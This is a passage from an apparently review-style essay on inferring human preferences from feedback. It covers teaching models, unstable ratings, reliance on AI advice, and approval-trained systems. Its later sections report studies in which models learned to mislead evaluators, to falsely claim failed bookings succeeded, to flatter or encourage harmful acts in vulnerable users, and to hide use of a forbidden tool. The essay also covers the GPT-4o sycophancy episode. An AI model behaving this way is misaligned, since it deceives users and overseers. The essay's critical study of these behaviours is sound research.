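In one case, she wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Instead of adding spinach, she waits. A robot that interprets her literally assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that she wants soup. The robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the team would cook the right dish out of four:

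| How reliably the person picks the best action | Robot expects no teaching | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| always | 71% | 100% |

These simulated people behaved exactly as each robot assumed, so the table shows how much teaching can help when both sides understand each other. It doesn't cover cases where the robot expects teaching and gets none.

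Milli and Dragan studied that mismatch. In their example, a robot watches a person walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to make the point. If it isn't, both use the pavement. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely at first. When a literal robot sees someone on the pavement, it puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one third. A pedagogic robot puts it at zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. The table gives the average squared error of the robot's estimate:

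| | Person is literal | Person is pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she is literal | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Robot assumes she is pedagogic | 0.25 | 0 |

Wrongly expecting a lesson is the worse mistake here, and Milli and Dragan prove that the same holds whenever the person and the robot share a goal. Let U be how well they do together. Its first letter shows whether the person is literal (L) or pedagogic (P), and its second shows which of the two the robot expects. Then

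$$U_{PP}\ge U_{PL}\ge U_{LL}\ge U_{LP}.$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does.

That definition excludes the people this question is mostly about. Someone who teaches from a false theory of the learner can do worse than someone who doesn't teach at all. An example is the user who marks down a long, accurate answer because she thinks this will make her own chatbot terser. The theorem doesn't cover her, and taking her rating literally would not be safe.

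### Real teachers

Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on data from 60 people who had moved around a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. In one condition, people were asked only to earn points. In the other, they also earned points for how well someone else did after seeing their moves. People in this second condition visited several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over tiles to show that those tiles were safe.

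The robots had to infer which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even when people were teaching, although this difference was not significant. In simulations where people followed the assumed teaching formula exactly, the pedagogic robot had done better than the literal one.

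Part of the reason may be that not everyone in the teaching condition taught. The teaching formula described 70% of the participants in that condition better than the literal formula did. In a simulation of such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must have departed from the formula in other ways too. The participants were also teaching another person, and people may teach a robot differently.

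A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' moves much better, but it did not help the pedagogic robot infer the safe colours. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse at inferring what they want. In their example, which has nine observations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives a lower joint probability to what the people wanted (0.125 against 0.148).

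The example depends on an error in the learner's assumptions, which treat two wishes as equally common when one is twice as common in the data. With the right proportions, the better predictor is also better at inferring wishes (0.148 against 0.128). So a developer who improves a model of people's behaviour may see no benefit until they also improve the assumptions about what people tend to want.

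### What the person thinks the robot believes

Teaching well requires some idea of what the learner already thinks. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person knows exactly what the robot believes. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues instead assume that the person estimates the robot's belief and updates that estimate as she watches the robot. Their method keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, then draws a new set of guesses according to those weights.

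In two simulated tasks, this method did better than three alternatives, including one that ignored the person's view of the robot's beliefs. However, the robot needed more than agreement about its beliefs to learn what the person wanted. When the researchers made the simulated person choose almost perfectly (β = 10), her estimate matched the robot's belief more closely than at β = 5, but the robot became less confident of her true goal. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that highly rational people take fewer informative actions.

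The study had no human participants, and the simulated person knew how the robot chose its actions. When the robot interprets her actions, the method replaces her estimate of the robot's belief with the robot's actual belief, assuming the two will eventually match. The robot therefore interprets each action as if her estimate were already correct. If a user leaves out her budget because she thinks an assistant already knows it, the assistant would have to track her mistaken estimate separately from what it knows to interpret the omission.

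### Beliefs about the AI's motives

In 2023, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people talk to the same chatbot after telling them it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who thought it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model.

Everyone used the same chatbot, but their conversations differed. Someone who expects a caring listener may write more warmly and get warmer replies, and the researchers found signs of such a feedback loop. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect real differences in the conversations being rated. When a company collects ratings from live conversations, a user's belief about the AI's motives then affects the ratings in two ways, by changing the conversation and by changing how the user judges it. A learning algorithm that accounted for each user's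 belief but treated the replies as given would correct only for the effect on judgement.

Other experiments measure how people treat an AI in games played for money. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* describes a study of 400 US residents who played a trust game with either an AI or a person. The researchers varied the partner's apparent warmth and competence separately, which is useful because someone who refuses an AI's help may think it means her harm or may think it will fail. But warmth is broader than motive, so people can find an AI cold without thinking it works for a shop.

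People may also treat an AI differently without holding any particular belief about its motives. A player who turns down an AI's offer may think the AI is greedy, or may just not mind denying money to a machine. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when their partner was an AI. By contrast, Treiman and colleagues found no clear difference between responses to AI and human partners in their first experiment.

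None of these experiments asked people with different beliefs about an AI's motives to compare the same pair of answers. An experiment like this would be the equivalent of the driving study, but for beliefs about motives, and it would be easy to run. Researchers could show everyone the same two laptop recommendations and tell half of them that a shop pays for the assistant.

### Labels without a stable preference

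Some labels may not express a settled preference, though all the explanations so far assume that the labeller has a preference, which her beliefs then influence. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better chatbot answer in each of 20 pairs. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had *rejected*, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice.

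Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. One participant chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with the name Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

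Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% drew on the answer the participant had really chosen and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. Language models did the initial sorting of the justifications. Participants who drew on their real choice seem to have remembered something about it without noticing the swap, or without mentioning it. The page showed only one answer, so participants had nothing to compare it with, and people generally have little reason to suspect that a website has altered their choice. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 91% of the choices were arbitrary.

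A person who fails to notice a swap may still have had a reason for the original choice. To find out whether a preference is stable, researchers need to ask for it more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated ratings in two public datasets. One person had rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

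Ghafouri and colleagues use the term *non-attitude* for an answer from someone who has no opinion, such as a rating of a routine greeting. They distinguish this from a *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. A constructed preference reflects some of what the person values, but it may change with the wording or the situation.

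They examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares describe only cases chosen for being inconsistent. The ratings differed by less than 15 points in about 80% of all 683 pairs of near-identical items in that dataset. In the other dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request with nearly the same meaning.

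Inconsistency doesn't average out, either. In the harm dataset, the less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A learner that modelled everyone as having the same values plus random noise would miss this pattern. But the pattern alone doesn't show that the less consistent raters lacked real opinions, since people who see little harm in a request may also take less care in rating it.

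### Telling the explanations apart

Non-attitudes alone cannot explain why randomly assigned groups differ by more than chance, because people who answer at random would do so whether or not they had seen the crash video. Random answers make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a belief about the car raises the share of cautious choices from 40% to 60% among answers that express a real preference. If half of all answers are coin flips, researchers will see a rise from 45% to 55%, and they will need about four times as many answers to detect it. The small effect in the driving study may therefore be larger among people with firm preferences.

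Constructed preferences are a more serious rival, because they predict the same result as a belief about the car. Someone who has just watched a crash may build her answer around danger without having concluded anything about this particular car. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary what the crash says about the car while keeping its effect on attention the same, and to repeat some of the comparisons:

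| Test | She changed her belief about the car | The crash brought danger to mind | She had no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again after a short break | mostly the same choice | the same choice, unless the effect fades | the choice often changes |
| Say that the crash involved a different car | little or no extra caution | extra caution | no consistent effect |
| Say that the car has trouble only when changing lanes | extra caution mainly in clips with lane changes | extra caution in all risky clips | no consistent effect |
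| Say that engineers have fixed the fault | extra caution mostly disappears | extra caution remains for a while | no consistent effect |

The researchers should also ask participants how likely they think the car is to crash, before and after each new piece of information. If beliefs drive the choices, people whose estimates change most should also change their choices most, and only where the chance of a crash matters. For instance, people who don't believe that the engineers fixed the fault should stay cautious, and averaging them with the rest would make the effect of belief look weaker than it is.

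Asking about crashes can bring danger to mind, so some participants should make their choices without seeing these questions. The main analysis should include everyone's choices, however confident they are. The four tests might still not rule out a change in how much people care about safety, just as they might not rule out a change in attention. To detect a change in values, the researchers could add choices about a car whose chance of crashing everyone knows. If people who saw the crash now give up more time for the same reduction in risk, their values have changed, at least for the moment.

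## Controlled experiments: relying on AI too much or too little

Few users compare clips or answers for a developer. Most just follow or ignore an assistant's suggestions, and either return the next day or don't. Companies can record this behaviour at almost no cost, but the records don't necessarily show what people like, because people follow advice they think is right and may be wrong about that. Researchers can measure how often people misjudge advice by giving them advice that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

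### Measuring reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition under which people rely on an AI appropriately if they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and act on the difference. That gives four cases:

| | She follows the advice | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | appropriate | under-reliance |
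| The AI is wrong | over-reliance | appropriate |

How often someone accepts advice says little about which of these cases she is in. Suppose Hana and Bea each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them, and each accepts its answer 80 times:

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 76 | 4 | 92 |
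| Bea | 60 | 20 | 60 |

Hana does better than the AI would alone. Bea relies on it both too much and too little, and would have got 80 right by agreeing with it every time. A log of acceptances would look the same for both of them.

A person's final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which she corrects a wrong answer, minus the share in which she rejects a right one. For Bea, that is 80 + 0 − 20 = 60.

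### Both mistakes in one experiment

Real people can look a lot like Bea. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave its verdict on each. The researchers chose the cars so that it agreed with three car experts 75% of the time. The table gives the share of all decisions, averaged over the experiment's four versions:

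| | Followed | Overrode |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| AI wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Participants rejected 28% of the AI's correct advice and accepted 61% of its wrong advice. They were correct 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less often than if they had always agreed with the AI.

Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications, or both. Those who saw everything accepted right advice more often than those who saw only the verdict (77% against 68%). They also overrode wrong advice less often (35% against 44%), but the four versions didn't differ detectably in how people handled wrong advice. The extra information seems to have made people agree with the advice more without making them better at judging it. Participants received a fixed payment however well they did, so people spending their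 own money might take more care.

Explanations do not reliably stop people from relying on AI too little, either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people kept rejecting correct AI predictions even though the predictions came with explanations.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

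The losses came from tasks where the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54). Where people were stronger, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One research group used the same set-up and equally accurate AIs for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

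Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They mention over-reliance and under-reliance as possible reasons for the losses, but don't separate the two. The formula for final accuracy implies that people who end up less accurate than the AI advising them must have rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Such rejections outnumbered corrections by four in a hundred cases on the hotel reviews, while corrections outnumbered rejections by 17 in a hundred on the birds. So results like the one for hotel reviews require a good deal of under-reliance, even though they might seem to show only that people trust AI too much.

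The same three researchers have since built an automated version, in which AI agents search for new studies of generative AI and extract the numbers. The researchers checked only small samples by hand. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although the second result rests on only 171 of the comparisons. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product.

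### Judging an answer by how it sounds

People accept wrong advice partly because they can't reliably tell from an answer how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people exam or trivia questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models assigned a higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. So the models' probabilities contained information about the reliability of their answers that their explanations didn't convey.

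Participants were also too confident in the models' answers to the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to easier questions could reasonably expect a higher score. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

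In a second experiment, the explanations included statements of how sure the model was, some of them misleading. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. But they did not answer the questions any better, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Some participants may have agreed with the AI because they had no better answer.

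A chatbot's conversational style can have a similar effect to the length of its explanations. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people ask a health chatbot a question. The chatbot gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found such claims more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Because everything they rated was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people more likely to believe true claims, which would reduce under-reliance.

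Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people check the answer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before going on, some could click it if they wanted, and some got nothing. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. People who choose to check may be more doubtful to begin with, so the required button is a cleaner test of whether checking itself reduces trust.

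### Judging an AI by its earlier answers

Users also decide what to ask an AI based on what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

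For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. In a statistical model of their judgements, the chance of a change was higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A single bad answer can therefore put someone off using an AI for tasks it would do well.

A more capable model can do worse in practice than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model succeed may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets two thirds right. She correctly uses the first model only for arithmetic, so it gets every problem she gives it right.

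To look for this in real models, the researchers compared eight models' answers with the statistical model's predictions of what people would expect from them. GPT-4 matched these expectations best of the eight for users who would rely on a model they thought was more than 50% likely to be right, and worst for users who needed 99% confidence. But at the 99% level, the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not observe people choosing what to use GPT-4 for.

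*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of more experience depends on whether people learn the right answers. Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

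When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they switched to the previously reliable assistant's answer 67% of the time and to the unreliable one's 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the reliable assistant had no advantage. The assistants were trying to persuade people on questions chosen to be hard for them, so ordinary users may be better at noticing errors.

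People learned from feedback which assistant to trust, but not which of its answers to trust. In an experiment that ended with a question the participant felt unsure about, assistants with a perfect record persuaded people to accept a false answer 96% of the time (among 24 people). Participants also couldn't tell why an assistant kept being wrong. They rated two explanations almost equally: that it had made mistakes, and that it had been instructed to mislead them. Someone who stops following an assistant may therefore doubt its ability, its honesty or both.

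### Developers who thought they were faster

In most of these experiments, people spent a few minutes on somebody else's questions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead studied experienced programmers doing their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

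The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions from their AI code editor, Cursor, and usually had to tidy up what they accepted. So they were not taking its output on faith, but they were wrong about whether using it saved time.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of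 the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The belief that AI saves them time was false for many developers in early 2025 but may be true for them now. If it is, a learner that still corrects for it as a mistake will introduce an error into its inferences.

### What acceptance, use and refusal reveal about preferences

As with the declined flight, what a learner infers from someone's reliance depends on what it assumes she believes. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a user and acting on a wrong one costs her α. If she thinks the answer has a chance b of being right, she should accept it when

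$$b-(1-b)\,\alpha>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \alpha<\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

This is the rule that Vafa and colleagues use for deciding when someone will rely on a model. Now take two users with the same values, who both think a mistake is ten times as bad as a right answer is good. One overrates her AI and the other underrates hers:

| | She believes it is right | It is really right | What she does | What a learner infers if it assumes her belief is accurate |
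|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 95% of the time | 60% of the time | accepts | α is below 1.5 |
| Second user | 60% of the time | 95% of the time | refuses | α is above 19 |

The learner infers that the first user hardly minds mistakes and that the second can barely tolerate them. An agent acting on these estimates would take risks that the first user would hate. It would also keep asking the second user for permission that she would gladly give if she knew how good the agent was.

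None of these studies fitted a reward function to people's acceptances, so the size of this error in practice is unknown. But Jones and colleagues' experiments do support the claim that acceptance depends on beliefs. In one, they varied both the assistant's track record and whether participants got feedback. Participants presumably all wanted the right answer, but how often they accepted the assistant's answer depended heavily on what they had learned about its accuracy.

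*Repeated use* raises the same problem. After the 2025 trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Suppose a task takes a developer 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A learner that has these times and assumes she knows them too will infer that AI makes the work more pleasant, by an amount worth at least 19 minutes to her. But if she believes the task takes 80 minutes with AI, she would use it even if she found it slightly unpleasant, so her continued use is almost no evidence of whether she enjoys it.

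Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed alone explains why so many kept using Cursor. They measured the false belief about speed and the continued use but did not test whether one caused the other. An experiment could test this by telling half the developers their own measured times and comparing how many in each half keep using the tool.

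Asking what people would pay for a tool doesn't avoid the problem. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because much of the benefit goes to employers, and suggests actually taking the tools away from some people. People would then answer more honestly, but someone who overestimates how much time a tool saves her would still pay too much for it.

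Refusal is ambiguous in more ways. A participant who rejected correct advice about a car may have thought that the AI was bad at pricing cars, that she was better at it, or that she ought to decide for herself. Only the last is a preference about delegating. Mishra and colleagues' results show how often people rejected correct advice, but not how often they did so for each of these reasons. Refusals are even harder to interpret when people don't consult the AI at all, because a user who gave up on an AI's arithmetic after one wrong sum leaves no record of the sums she did by hand.

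In each case, a further measurement could separate the preference from the belief:

| What she does | How it can happen without the preference | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| accepts an answer | She thinks it is right, or has no better one. | Ask how likely she thinks it is to be right, then tell her the truth and let her choose again. |
| keeps using a tool | She overestimates the time it saves. | Show her how long her tasks took with and without it, and see whether she continues. |
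| refuses help | She thinks the AI will fail, or that she knows better. | Offer her help that someone has already checked. If she still refuses, she may want to do the task herself. |

These measurements are easiest when the goal is known. In the experiments with factual questions, researchers could call a choice over-reliance because they knew the right answer and could assume that participants wanted it. When a user accepts an AI's draft of a difficult letter, the company doesn't know what she wanted to say or whether she would have noticed if the draft got it wrong. The company could first estimate her trust from tasks with checkable answers, as in Reddy and colleagues' two-step method. But Vafa and colleagues found that people seldom carry their judgement of an AI from one question to an unrelated one, so her trust in its arithmetic may be a poor guide to her trust in its letters.

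## Trained and deployed systems: what models learn from mistaken users

A company can train its assistant on people's approval without knowing why they approve. Lang and colleagues proved that this can lead to deceptive inflation if people misjudge what the assistant did, but their proof assumes that labellers follow a formula. Two claims still need evidence from real people and products: that training on approval favours behaviour that doesn't benefit the people who approve, and that they approve because of a false belief about the AI. The first claim is much better supported.

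### More convincing answers that were no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The models had about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024.

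For the questions, the researchers trained one version on a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

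Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | Judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
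| questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, people ended up misjudging more than half of the answers.

After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for its wrong answers, while the original model often contradicted itself. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. One passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

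Evaluators who approved an answer were stating that they believed it was right, so this experiment measures false belief directly. Flattery is an unlikely explanation for the results, because the texts and puzzles had nothing to do with the evaluators, who earned twice as much for a correct judgement about a question as for an incorrect one. Carelessness is also unlikely, because they spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less.

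### Training with the text left out

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the texts so short that the model didn't have enough information to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the text. Under these conditions, a model can do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

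Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full text, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Without the text, the new model's accuracy stayed close to chance.

They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, which slightly overstates its role. When they reran the original set-up, accuracy fell as the reward rose. With the newer model, accuracy did not fall even without the text, so the choice of model or prompt must have mattered too. But the reward still rose with little gain in accuracy, close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

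Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model didn't have the text because human judges in an earlier study hadn't read all of it either. They reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming tasks and limited the length of the programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be a more ordinary explanation for the unreadable programs.

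Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluations, so their work doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more wrong answers. It does cast doubt on how often normal training would produce such a model. Together, the two studies fit the theory of Lang and colleagues quite well, since training made answers more persuasive when the judge could not check them and more accurate when it could.

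### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Carroll, who helped to write this critique, also co-led an earlier study of a different kind of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies get such ratings from users for free, but have to pay labellers for theirs. In the study, other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to give more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

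They created four situations, which differ in whether the user has to be wrong about the AI in order to approve:

| Situation | What earns approval | What the model learned | Does approval need a false belief about the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tries to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails. | news that the booking worked | to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | Yes. The user can't see that the tool failed. |
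| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs. | encouragement | to encourage it | No. The user may just want support. |
| A user asks a political question. | agreement | to agree with even extreme views | No. The user may just like agreement. |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful. | a good experience after trying it | to leave out the drawbacks | Partly. The user doesn't know what the model left out. |

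The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training and showed almost none of it outside the last situation. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Those models are also from 2024, but a similar effect appeared in 2026 in Li and colleagues' search agents, which learned to rely on a forbidden tool that the evaluator couldn't see.

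In the second situation, the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest sensible advice. It could identify the 2% because their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the effect did not depend on this cue.

Average approval would not reveal that a model treats some users differently. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up only to honest advice and 2% only to encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98% approval. If it gives the 2% encouragement instead, approval rises to 100%, which the company would see as a small improvement.

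The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the behaviour, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

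When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so someone who read it to learn the model's intentions could form a new false belief about them.

The researchers simulated all the users and chose what those users would reward. The study shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many people give it.

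### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings probably contributed because they can favour agreeable answers.

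OpenAI gives no weights for these signals, but an invented example shows how they could affect which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score if user ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

OpenAI let a small number of users try the update before release, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in training, so it was poorly suited to showing that those ratings were misleading. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began to restore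 the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account adds that it is "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

This is good evidence that a leading company trained on user approval and got a model it considered bad for users. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause, since OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and made several changes at once. It provides no evidence about what users believed. Some may have thought ChatGPT had judged their ideas on merit, and others may have enjoyed the praise without taking it seriously.

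### Conversations that people rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, a much larger study published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, that could leave people worse off by their own standards. They used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by three risks, which they call *disempowerment potential*: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement with its own, or take over actions that ought to express her values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

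To find out how people felt about such conversations, they classified another set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held in every subject area, so people rating personal conversations more generously than coding sessions doesn't fully explain the difference.

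The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted or made a judgement against their own values. Some users, for instance, had sent a partner a message that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me".

Anthropic summarises this as a gap between how people see such conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. The study compared different conversations, each with its own rating, so it does not show that the same people changed their minds. "Afterwards" means later in the same conversation, when some users returned to report what had happened. The classifier also treated expressions of regret as signs of harm, so the low ratings of those conversations are unsurprising. To learn how often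 people come to regret conversations they rated positively, researchers would have to ask the same people again after they had acted.

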